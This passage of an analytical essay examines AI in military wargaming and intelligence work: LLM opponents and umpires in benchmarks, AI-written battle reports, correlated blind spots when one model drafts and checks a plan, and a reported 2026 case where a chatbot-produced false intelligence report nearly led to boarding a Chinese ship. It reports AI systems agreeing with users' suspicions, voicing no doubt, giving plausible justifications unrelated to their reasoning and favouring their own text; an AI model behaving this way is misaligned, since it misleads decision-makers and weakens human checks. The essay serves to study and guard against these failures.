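| Understand the situation on the map | 424 | 79.9 | 58.2 (Doubao-v1) |
| Read the opponent | 420 | 77.9 to 85.7 | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Choose a policy | 364 | 45.0 to 92.3 | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) |

On the third task, GPT-4.1 beat the average players but scored about 21 points below the experts and 32 below the elite. The second task is closer to what a red cell does. In part of it, Yin and colleagues told the model how much risk an opponent liked to take and asked what he would do next. When the opponent liked risk, DeepSeek R1 scored 31.1 and people without special training scored 80.0. As in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the models made poor use of a description of a person's character.

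Yin and colleagues also had an LLM from the Chinese company Zhipu play whole games, with ordinary code turning its objectives into moves. Across 16 scenarios, it won 63% of its games against one of the platform's two demonstration opponents and 19% against the other. In six scenarios it never beat the second opponent. A staff that tested the LLM only against the first opponent might have thought it fairly good.

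AI can now do at least as well as these figures show, because the models date from 2025 or earlier. The scoring of the policy task is also flawed, because a version of Qwen 2.5 VL marked the answers and Qwen 2.5 VL was one of the models tested.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 situations from wars since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model received a description of the forces, terrain and civilians, and returned a course of action. Judges gave up to three points each for the choice of targets and the allocation of forces, and up to two each for timing and for keeping one's own troops alive. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced their models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in use as a leading model in September 2026. Three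 large open models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick, did worse. Three small models that can run on a laptop, Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, averaged about 0.2, and their plans mostly broke the laws of war.

No opponent responded to these plans, so WARBENCH measures planning more than play. But Li and colleagues also degraded the intelligence given to the models, which is directly relevant to an AI playing the enemy, since it too should have incomplete or unreliable information. Claude's score fell to 0.74 when they removed 40% of the description and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. When they replaced 40% with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, it fell to 0.48. The models seldom became cautious or asked for clarification. With little information, they tended to compare troop numbers and ignore the rest. With conflicting reports, they tended to pick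 one and follow it.

A real commander with two contradictory reports about the river might hold his reserve for an hour until a patrol comes back. An AI player that picks one report and moves at once may be easier to deceive. If the brigade's plan includes a feint, it may work better in the game than it would in a real battle.

### What AI players could add

If a fault in a plan appears in 5% of games, it takes 59 independent games to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No staff will play that many by hand, but AI players could play them overnight, and thousands more over a week, with the enemy's reserve in a different place each time.

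AI players also have no career to risk by defeating a general's plan, whereas an intelligence officer who does so still has to work for that general and could lose a promotion. They are cheap enough for a brigade that has no red team and would otherwise have an officer read the enemy's moves from a script. Even a mediocre AI player might be an improvement on that.

An AI player's freedom from rank is limited because the staff writes its prompt. If the prompt tells it to follow the intelligence section's model of the enemy, it will play the enemy the staff already expects. When the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 restricted Paul Van Riper's moves, he stepped down and told people why. An AI player can't protest in this way. If the staff restarts a game with tighter limits on it, it plays the new game, and nobody outside the room will hear of the first one unless someone keeps the log.

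Playing a wargame many times also produces a lot of text. Payne's 21 games generated about 780,000 words of reasoning, which would take 52 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A staff that plays a thousand games will read summaries of them, so how much the staff learns depends on how good the summaries are.

How closely an AI player must resemble the real enemy depends on what the staff wants to learn from the game. If the AI player sends the reserve along a farm track that nobody had noticed and reaches the bridge at hour 4, the staff can confirm on a map that tanks could make the move in that time. The finding is then sound whether or not the real enemy thinks like an LLM. But if the AI player gives up the town in 80 games out of 100, that result is evidence about the real enemy only if the AI player makes decisions the way he does.

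The studies described here give little reason to believe that an AI opponent decides as a real adversary would. Payne's models played against other models. Lamparth and colleagues compared theirs with American experts, and Yin and colleagues compared theirs with players on a Chinese platform. No study compared a model's decisions with those of an adversary in an actual war, and the two that involved people found large differences. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

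Better models will probably play better, but this could make them less realistic opponents. An AI player that coordinates every unit perfectly would make the enemy seem stronger than it is, as RAND's games before 2022 did with the Russian army. A staff looking for faults in a plan may well prefer an enemy that is too strong to one that is too weak, but it should not use the same games to estimate how many troops it needs.

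### How steady is an AI umpire?

An umpire has more influence on a game than any player. The wargamer Stephen Downes-Martin argues that umpires are not the neutral controllers they are usually taken to be, and that analysts should study their behaviour as they study the players'. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applies that idea to AI judges, which software developers already widely use to grade other AI systems' work.

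Earlier research found that AI judges may favour an answer because of its position in a list or because it is longer. They also tend to favour their own text, and this bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. In a wargame, a long and confident order could therefore beat a short and sensible one. If the umpire and the brigade's AI player run on the same model, the umpire may rule for the brigade when the outcome is unclear. Summary figures can hide these biases, because two judges that agree on most verdicts can still give quite different scores.

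Epstein sets out eleven practices for AI judging, most of them taken from wargaming. For example, umpires should record the reason for each ruling, and organisers should rotate umpires or use a panel and take the median of its estimates. A judge should be able to answer "not sure", and someone who did not write the rules should audit the log. Epstein adds some practices of his own, such as showing before the game that each side could really take a different path. For Payne's games, this would mean checking whether a model could ever have gained by conceding.

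Epstein tested only part of this list. He used nine recorded games of an exercise about the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at the company Hugging Face. In those games, players following fixed scripts had attempted 378 actions. For each attempt, the player stated a chance of success and the arguments for and against. An umpire turned these into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the original die rolls and changed only the umpire.

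In one example, a player claims a 60% chance of success. Under the rulebook, this becomes a target of 9 on a 20-sided die, which 12 of the 20 faces reach. The player also adds 2 to the roll for listing two more arguments for the action than against it. The die shows 10, so the total is 12 and the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling without the rulebook, sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the same roll fails. The player's chance of success was in effect 70% under the rulebook, compared with 45% under Gemini's ruling.

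Epstein compared the rulebook alone with AI judges that could adjust the rulebook's result within limits, AI judges that ruled freely, and a panel of four AI judges from different developers, each ruling freely. He then ran some of the judges again on the same actions, and the table shows how many results changed.

| How the judge ruled | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted the rulebook's result | 2.9% | 6.1% |
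| Ruled freely | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Replacing one judge with the other changed the results by only about 3 percentage points more than running the same judge twice, and nine games are too few to confirm even that small difference. So a headquarters with an AI umpire should think more about whether to give it a rulebook than about which model to buy.

Even a small chance that each ruling will change on a second run adds up over a game. Suppose the crossing succeeds only if ten rulings all favour the brigade, and each has a 15% chance of changing. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one ruling changes is 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰). If each ruling has a 3% chance of changing, it is 26%.

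The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, 24 in the players' favour and 16 against them. These reversals largely cancelled out in the totals, with 271 actions succeeding under the rulebook and 279 under the panel. A staff that checked only whether its AI umpire was too generous overall would miss these disagreements.

Epstein counted how many rulings each of the exercise's four published findings depended on. One depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every judge's first run. Another, which depended on 15, appeared in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and that count changed every time Epstein ran a judge again. In the staff's game at the river, the brigade kept its bridge because of a single ruling about the air strike. With an AI umpire that rules freely, the staff could have lost the bridge just by running the umpire again.

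Two of the borrowed safeguards failed. Epstein expected the panel's members to disagree most about the rulings that were likely to change, but their disagreement didn't predict which rulings those were. The members could also say they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Human umpires sometimes admit when they don't know enough to rule, but a staff can't count on these models to do so unless it finds a way to prompt them to express doubt.

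The experiment measured the consistency of rulings, not their accuracy, because nobody knows which rulings were right. The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it starts from the player's own estimate, so an overconfident player gets a ruling that is too generous every time. The test covered only one exercise, which was not about combat, and the players could not react. Epstein runs the company that owns the exercise, and he used Claude to write the analysis scripts and draft the text. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

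In WARBENCH, Li and colleagues tested the accuracy of AI judges by comparing them with human experts on whether a plan broke the laws of war in 27 cases. The judges agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time on average when they had a checklist written by military lawyers, and 71.1% without it. They wrongly condemned 6.2% of the lawful plans with the checklist and 20.0% without it. With only 27 cases, each case accounts for nearly four percentage points, and checking a plan against a legal list is easier than deciding who wins a firefight. Still, like Epstein's result, this suggests that AI umpires do better with written rules.

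### When a model writes the report

Zhang and Li, who work for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, built a system that writes reports on simulated battles (*Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, 2025). It takes a description of the scenario and either summary figures for both sides or files that record how each unit's state changed over time. It can write five kinds of report. Some analyse a single battle, others compare ten runs of the same case, and others identify which change of equipment or setting made the difference and recommend one.

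Zhang and Li found that a language model produced poor reports from a single request, so they divided the work into steps. The model first extracts the data for the charts, then reconstructs what happened, then evaluates it. Ordinary programs draw the charts and calculate hit rates, because language models are unreliable at both. They also prompt the model to check its own work at each step. A report takes one to five minutes to produce.

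Three people and three commercial AI products scored the results out of ten. The method raised the people's score for the best model from 6.0 to 7.8 on the report on repeated runs, and from 8.3 to 9.0 on the simplest report. The three models tested, DeepSeek-R1-70B and two versions of Qwen3, date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

The scores are a poor measure of whether the reports were correct. Accuracy counted for 30% of the mark, as much as practicality, and completeness and layout made up the rest. A report with the lowest possible mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 7.3, which is more than some of the system's reports got. Zhang and Li give only the combined scores and don't count the errors. One of the AI products that marked the reports was a DeepSeek model, related to the one that wrote them.

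The report comparing different settings is the most ambitious of the five and the riskiest for a commander, because the model writes it from its own earlier summaries, not from the raw records. If the summary of one battle leaves out that the bridge was finished only because an umpire overruled a result, the comparison will leave it out too. To check a final sentence such as "earlier crossing times improve the chance of success", a reader has to go through two layers of machine-written text to reach the log.

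An AI writer has an advantage over a human one, who knows which findings will annoy the general and may soften them out of nervousness. The AI could state that the enemy destroyed the bridge in 70 games out of 100 and identify those games by number. Whether it does depends on the prompt, and a prompt that asks for "constructive recommendations" may produce a softened report.

### One model in every seat

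The simplest arrangement for a headquarters is to buy one model and use it for everything. According to Drinkall, Thunderforge, the Pentagon's campaign-planning project, is meant to both draft operations plans and carry out "automated wargaming of courses of action". Such a system could easily use the same model to write a plan and to test it.

Suppose one model drafts a plan and misses 20% of its faults, and a second model that checks the plan also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 4% of the faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But a checker that resembles the drafter will tend to miss the same faults. If it misses 80% of the faults that the drafter missed, 16% get past both (0.2 × 0.8), four times as many. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of correlated errors.

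| Out of 1,000 faults | Independent checker | Checker with the drafter's blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| The drafter misses | 200 | 200 |
| The checker misses, among those 200 | 40 | 160 |
| The checker misses, among the 800 the drafter caught | 160 | 40 |
| The checker misses in total | 200 | 200 |
| Get past both | 40 | 160 |

Both checkers miss 200 faults out of 1,000, so a buyer who tested each alone would rate them equally good. To see the difference, the buyer would have to compare which faults each one misses.

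The problem is worse in a wargame, because the commander learns of a fault in the plan only if the enemy player exploits it, the umpire lets the result stand and the writer reports it. If the drafter has missed a fault and each of the other three does its part 80% of the time, the commander learns of it 51% of the time (0.8³). If the player shares the drafter's blind spots and exploits the fault only 20% of the time, the commander learns of it 13% of the time, even though the umpire and the writer still do their parts 80% of the time.

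At the river, the drafting model might treat the road as firm because the map marks it as a main road. Playing the enemy, the same model would not try to lure the brigade's tanks onto it after rain. As umpire, it would let them pass at full speed, and in writing the report, it would state that the tanks arrived on time. Giving the model a different role in each prompt doesn't change what it has learned about roads.

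Models from different developers should share fewer mistakes, but they learn from much of the same text and can still make the same ones. In a separate test on Australian clinical policy that Epstein cites, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to a question, and an AI auditor agreed with them even though it had the official document to check against.

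## How unchecked AI assessments enter military decisions

If a staff finds that its AI umpire ruled badly, it can replay the game. AI systems also help write the intelligence assessments on which real operations depend, and a staff may discover an error there only after forces have moved. Wargames take their starting data from the same assessments. If an assessment puts the enemy's tank reserve 50 km from the river when it is actually 20 km away, the brigade will plan its crossing around the wrong distance, and the red cell will probably start the game from it too.

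### The report on the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

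The report was an AI-generated assessment, a judgement that an AI system wrote wholly or in part. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which closely follows CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

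According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the mixture of open and secret material to the chatbot. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know whether that is right or whether the chatbot retrieved the material from government databases. An analyst who chose the material at least knew what had gone in, but if the chatbot retrieved it, perhaps nobody knew.

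Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They found that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the operation stopped.

CNN's four unnamed sources all described preparations to intercept the ship. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes the detail about the boarding party to only two of them, while other outlets attribute it to all four. The evidence is therefore stronger for the plan to intercept than for how close it came to happening. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command did not immediately answer the news agency AFP's questions about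 the episode, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so readers cannot verify this. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding, though an official's worry would be understandable.

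### From a manifest to a finished report

Nobody has published the chatbot's answer, but an invented example shows how such a mistake can happen without anyone making up a fact. Suppose the manifest lists high-strength metal tubes, which engineers can use in centrifuges that enrich uranium and in many ordinary machines. A chatbot might write that the cargo is "consistent with" an enrichment programme. That is true but tells the analyst very little, because the cargo is just as consistent with a factory order. If the next summary drops the words "consistent with", it will wrongly present the cargo as nuclear components. A language model can also invent an item, which is easier to catch by checking the manifest.

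Combining sources can also cause errors. In the WARBENCH tests, models that received conflicting reports tended to pick one and follow it. Suppose an intercepted message suggested that the ship's cargo was sensitive, but public shipping records suggested that it was machine parts. A chatbot that behaved like those models would pick one account, and the analyst might never learn that the sources disagreed.

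The analyst also loses provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. Someone who reads an intercept and a shipping record separately can say which of them points to a nuclear cargo, and how strongly. A chatbot's fused answer gives only a single conclusion, and it may count one source twice. For example, if a website repeated a rumour that began with the intercept, the chatbot might treat the website and the intercept as independent evidence.

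The report's standard format may have done as much damage as the original mistake. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the standard report as a kind of document that military decision-makers are used to trusting. They had some reason to trust it, because when people wrote every report, correct headings and careful phrasing suggested that a trained analyst had spent hours on it and that a colleague had perhaps read it. An AI system produces the same headings and phrasing in seconds, even when little work supports them. Like the AI umpires in Epstein's experiment, it also tends not to express doubt unless asked.

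Officials apparently learned that AI was involved only when they re-examined the report. If the report had said that a chatbot identified the cargo, some reader would probably have asked to see the manifest before aircraft took off.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It can lead people to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning, or to act on a false warning. In the case of the ship, it explains the analyst's behaviour better than that of the officers who prepared the boarding. If the officers didn't know that a machine had identified the cargo, they were trusting a colleague rather than the machine.

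Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After some practice, they judged ten partly obscured pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

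In the experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. This fits a complaint from several of CNN's sources, reported by Outlook India, that younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the results for those with the most background must reflect familiarity with AI more than tested knowledge of it.

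Future officers may do better. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The table shows how often people in each group changed their answers after receiving advice.

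| Advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI system | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser described as extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still in testing and training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but a similar ratio between the groups. In the easier rounds, where the picture was clear enough for participants to check the answer themselves, the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that their education may be the reason, though they say they can't prove it.

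Another possible reason is that the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right during practice, compared with 52% for the public, who did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick to their first answer. An analyst who asks a chatbot about unfamiliar industrial cargo may have the same problem, even with training in AI.

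The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in a headquarters if the testing were real. In the experiment, however, the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was no guide to whether the advice was right. The format of an intelligence report can mislead officers in the same way if it no longer reflects how carefully someone prepared the contents.

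Better tools may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more such errors with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Someone who has checked a chatbot's answers 50 times and found nothing wrong will probably skip the 51st check. Researchers at the Wharton business school reported in January 2026 that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and even relied on results they knew were wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026).

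None of these participants faced an analyst's situation. The cadets had only seconds to decide and risked nothing by being wrong, whereas an analyst usually has longer and knows that troops may act on the answer. But the cadets could check the advice by looking at a picture, while checking the ship's cargo would have meant finding the manifest, reading the intercepts and perhaps asking an engineer.

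### How often a nuclear alarm would be right

Even a careful analyst with an accurate tool can badly overestimate how likely an alarm is to be correct if the thing the tool detects is rare. In an invented example, 1 ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and an AI tool flags 95% of those ships and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The table shows the results when a staff uses the tool on 100,000 ships.

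| Cargo | Ships | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear components | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Anything else | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 | 97,907 |

The tool classifies 98% of the ships correctly, but only 95 of its 2,093 alarms are right, or about 1 in 22. A navy that boarded every flagged ship would board about 21 harmless ones for each that carried nuclear components. The tool is still useful because the staff can concentrate on 2,093 ships instead of 100,000, but an alarm alone can't justify a boarding. Rewriting the alarm as a formal report doesn't improve the odds, since the report adds no evidence.

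The analyst already had intelligence reporting about the Chinese ship's manifest, so the ship was not a random one. If 1 in 50 ships with such reporting carries nuclear components, the same tool's alarms are right 49% of the time. Earlier evidence therefore matters a great deal, provided it is separate from what the tool used. If the chatbot's assessment used the same reporting that drew attention to the ship, an analyst who combines the two counts that reporting twice.

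The result also depends on the 2% false-alarm rate, which can rise if the tool tends to agree with its user. Suppose an analyst who suspects a ship asks, "Could this cargo be for a nuclear programme?" and the chatbot also says yes for half of the harmless ships. There are then 95 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so the chance that a flagged ship carries nuclear components is about 1 in 527. That is little better than the 1 in 1,000 the analyst started with, but the analyst now has a page of argument supporting the suspicion.

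Researchers at Princeton found something similar in a February 2026 study. A popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as confirming evidence does, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth", according to a passage from the study quoted in Washington Technology. It is unknown whether the analyst in this case already suspected a nuclear cargo, but the suspicion would have been natural during a war fought partly over Iran's nuclear programme.

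### Maven and the speed of the war with Iran

The American military adopted these tools mainly to decide faster. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision and machine learning to identify targets. Before 2026, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. In the war with Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that its AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds.

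Speed has military value because a missile launcher may move within the hour, and a correct report of its position is useless if it arrives the next day. Some of the 2,000 people in the older cell were probably carrying messages and copying coordinates, which software does better. But others were probably checking one another's work, and a headquarters that replaces them all also loses those checks.

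The people who remain may also have less time to check. Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster, The Indian Express reports. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for giving three million military and civilian staff access to advanced models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted the department's GenAI.mil platform as a way to "conduct deep research" and "format documents" at unprecedented speed, as quoted in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The analyst used AI for both tasks, though it is not clear that he or she used GenAI.mil.

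Faster targeting also gives a headquarters an impressive number to report. Futurism's *Moral Hazard* cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure that the American military attacked more than 3,000 targets in Iran using intelligence gathered with Anthropic's model Claude. That figure measures how much the military was doing, but not whether the plan was succeeding, and a headquarters that counts targets can neglect to ask. At the river, the brigade could destroy 30 of the 40 targets on its list with artillery and still lose the bridge to a tank reserve that wasn't listed.

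An assessment of the war plan had to answer harder questions, such as whether destroying one more missile site made Iran's leaders more likely to give in or the Strait of Hormuz more likely to stay open. Past wargames had given a discouraging answer to the second question. A targeting system cannot answer either question by identifying buildings in photographs, however accurately. A commander who receives a new target count every morning and an assessment of the enemy's intentions once a month will find the count easier to discuss.

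### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, at the start of the war, a missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. Because the American military was using AI to select targets on a large scale, many people suspected that AI had chosen the school.

The American inquiry's reported findings don't establish that. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators found two central failures. The military missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and its computer systems did not exchange information. Both failures could have happened without AI. They also support a case for using more AI, since software that searched every database might have found the note.

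AI could still have contributed by increasing the number of targets. If a headquarters misses one such warning for every 1,000 targets it attacks, it will probably make no such mistake with 100 targets. With 3,000, it should expect about three, even if its staff are no more careless than before. To find out whether this happened at Minab, investigators would have to establish not only whether AI had picked the school, but also how long each person spent on that target and whether the pace of the campaign had shortened the review.

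A false claim about the ship reached everyone who could act on it. A headquarters that responded by making reports harder to circulate could make it more likely that true warnings fail to reach the people who need them, as happened with the school.

Rules about human approval may not prevent either one. Outlook India reports that a source familiar with current policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. People approved the interception of the ship based on a report they had no reason to doubt.

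### The same errors without AI

People made mistakes like these long before chatbots existed. In 1993 American intelligence claimed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed the ship, which spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched its cargo in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. As far as anyone knows, that false report about a Chinese ship did more damage than the one in 2026.

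People can also die when operators distrust a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The opposite error occurred in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two accidents after their automated systems failed to recognise friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of leaving the batteries on their automatic settings. The West Point experiment also supports the objection, since the cadets followed advice from a human about as often as advice from AI.

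So people were acting on reports they hadn't checked before AI came along. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." That speed also means a headquarters has more bad ideas to deal with. Suppose an analyst can investigate 20 ships a month by hand or 1,000 with AI, and the error rates in the table apply to both methods.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ships investigated each month | 20 | 1,000 |
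| False alarms | About 5 a year | About 20 a month |
| Nuclear cargoes found | About 1 in 4 years | Almost 1 a month |

This is a strong argument for using AI, because an analyst working by hand would miss nearly every nuclear cargo. But the officers who check alarms now receive 50 times as many. If the number of officers stays the same, they can spend only one-fiftieth as much time on each alarm, and false alarms look as professional as true ones.

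Many analysts who ask the same model may also get the same wrong answer and treat their agreement as confirmation. Different agencies use different tools, which could reduce this risk, but a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so two tools with different names may share a model.

A person's error is also easier to investigate. A superior can ask an analyst why they thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and may learn of an assumption the report left out. A chatbot will answer the same question, but it may give a plausible justification that has little to do with how it reached the conclusion. Unless someone saved the query and the documents the chatbot used, investigators have only its explanation as evidence.

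People caught the error in time, which shows that human review can work even late in an operation, but one success doesn't show how often it works. Another of CNN's sources said that similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to The Indian Express. The case became known because officials discovered the mistake. If nobody had rechecked the manifest and the boarding party had found only machine parts, the military might have concluded that the ship had unloaded its nuclear cargo somewhere else.

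## Ways to check an AI-assisted assessment before a plan is adopted

Officials didn't catch the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship until military aircraft were in the air. A planning staff can look for such mistakes before a plan is adopted, but it can't check every sentence, so it has to pick the claims that would change the plan if they were false.

Suppose a division plans to attack an enemy tank brigade that holds a town, and an AI-generated assessment reports that the brigade has fuel for only two days. The staff therefore sets the attack for dawn three days later, when it expects the enemy's tanks to be stranded, and lends most of the division's anti-tank missiles to a neighbouring unit. If the fuel claim is wrong, the attackers will face a tank counterattack without the weapons to stop it. The assessment also describes the enemy's morale, but the staff does not need to check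 that description because the plan does not depend on it.

The staff can run six checks. The times below are rough estimates for checking one claim in a headquarters with access to the raw intelligence.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark what AI wrote | Machine text that readers take for an analyst's work | Whether the text is right | 5 minutes |
| Trace the claim to its sources | Sources that the tool invented, misread or counted twice | Facts the tool left out | 1 to 2 hours |
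| Ask someone who hasn't seen the answer | Omissions | Mistakes that both share | 1 hour |
| Change one input | Hidden assumptions, and inputs the tool ignores | Anything nobody entered | 30 minutes |
| Play the plan against a human red cell | Enemy moves the planners didn't expect | False starting data | 3 hours |
| Record dissent for the commander | A disputed claim that looks settled | Doubts that nobody voices | 20 minutes |

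Together the checks take six or seven hours, or less if some run at the same time. The game comes late because it takes the most effort and needs the best starting data the other checks can supply. But the chief of staff has to choose someone to judge the question independently before the assessment is circulated, because afterwards everyone will know its answer.

### Marking and tracing

The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires a label on any product, such as a document or an image, that AI helped to make. The directive's own foreword contains a good example, a note that AI helped with the cover page and the foreword and that people alone wrote and reviewed the rest.

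Labeling a whole document is easier than marking individual sentences, but readers will stop noticing the label once every report carries one. In the fuel case, the staff marks the sentence, so readers can see that a language model wrote the claim about two days and an analyst wrote the paragraphs around it. The mark is lost if someone retypes the sentence on a briefing slide without it.

Next, an analyst opens the three sources that the assessment cites. The first is a radio intercept in which a supply officer says he has two days of fuel left, but he belongs to just one of the brigade's three battalions. The second is an allied intelligence summary that calls the brigade short of fuel, and its footnote leads back to the same intercept. The third is a set of drone photographs of the brigade's fuel depot. The tool estimated a stock of 600,000 litres from the number of tanker trucks, then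 divided it by a handbook consumption figure of 300,000 litres a day.

The three sources amount to one battalion's complaint and one calculation. The tool read the photographs and the handbook correctly, and the staff can learn nothing more by tracing its sources. If a tool can't show where a claim came from, the staff should treat the claim as a planning assumption, no matter how confidently it is worded.

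JSP 936 also says that where AI gives "advice" to an operator, people should identify other sources of information and their provenance so they can judge how far the AI is influencing the decision. The directive uses "should" for good practice and "must" for obligations, so this is weaker than the rule on labels, although tracing sources is a much more useful check.

### A second opinion and a changed input

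A logistics officer now receives the photographs, the intercept and the handbook, with the question "How many days of fighting does this brigade have fuel for?" She doesn't see the tool's answer, because people who have seen a number tend to keep their own estimates close to it. Asking "Can you confirm that they will run out of fuel by Thursday?" would give the answer away.

She says three days. The tool counted only the fuel in the depot, but the vehicles' own tanks hold perhaps another 300,000 litres. Tracing the tool's figures to their sources could not have revealed this omission, because the tool had quoted them correctly.

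But both used the handbook's figure of 300,000 litres a day, so their agreement on it is not evidence that it is right. This is a correlated error, and a second AI tool might well have made it too.

To find it, the staff should first run the tool several times with the same inputs, because the answer may change by chance, as it did with the AI umpires that Epstein tested. The staff then changes one input at a time and runs the tool again. Suppose five unchanged runs all give two days, and the staff then doubles the fuel in the depot. The answer should rise to four days. If it stays at two, the tool is probably repeating the supply officer's phrase rather than calculating.

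Then the staff changes its assumption about what the enemy is doing. The handbook's figure is for an attacking brigade. A brigade sitting in a town with most of its engines off might burn 100,000 litres of fuel a day.

| Fuel counted | Brigade attacks | Brigade sits still |
|---|---|---|
| Depot only, 600,000 litres | 2 days | 6 days |
| Depot and vehicles, 900,000 litres | 3 days | 9 days |

The plan assumes that the enemy brigade will sit in the town for three days and then be unable to move. But sitting still for three days burns only 300,000 of its 900,000 litres of fuel. On the morning of the attack it will have 600,000 litres left, enough for the two days of hard fighting that the staff thought it had at the start.

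This check took half an hour and found the largest error in the assessment. It would not have found a second fuel depot hidden in a wood, because nobody had entered one in the data.

### The red cell and the commander's page

An officer then plays the enemy brigade's commander. In the first game he has 900,000 litres of fuel. As the staff could have guessed from the table, he keeps his engines off, waits for the attack and counterattacks that evening, when the division has few missiles to stop him.

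The second game takes only another hour because the units are already on the map. This time the staff gives the enemy player the assessment's original figure of two days of fuel. He attacks on the first night, while the division's artillery is still on the road, because every day he waits uses fuel he can't replace. The plan therefore fails even if the assessment is right. The planners had assumed a fuel shortage would keep the enemy in place, and refining the fuel estimate would not have corrected that assumption.

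If the staff had skipped the earlier checks, it would have played only the two-day version and never seen the counterattack on the day of its own attack.

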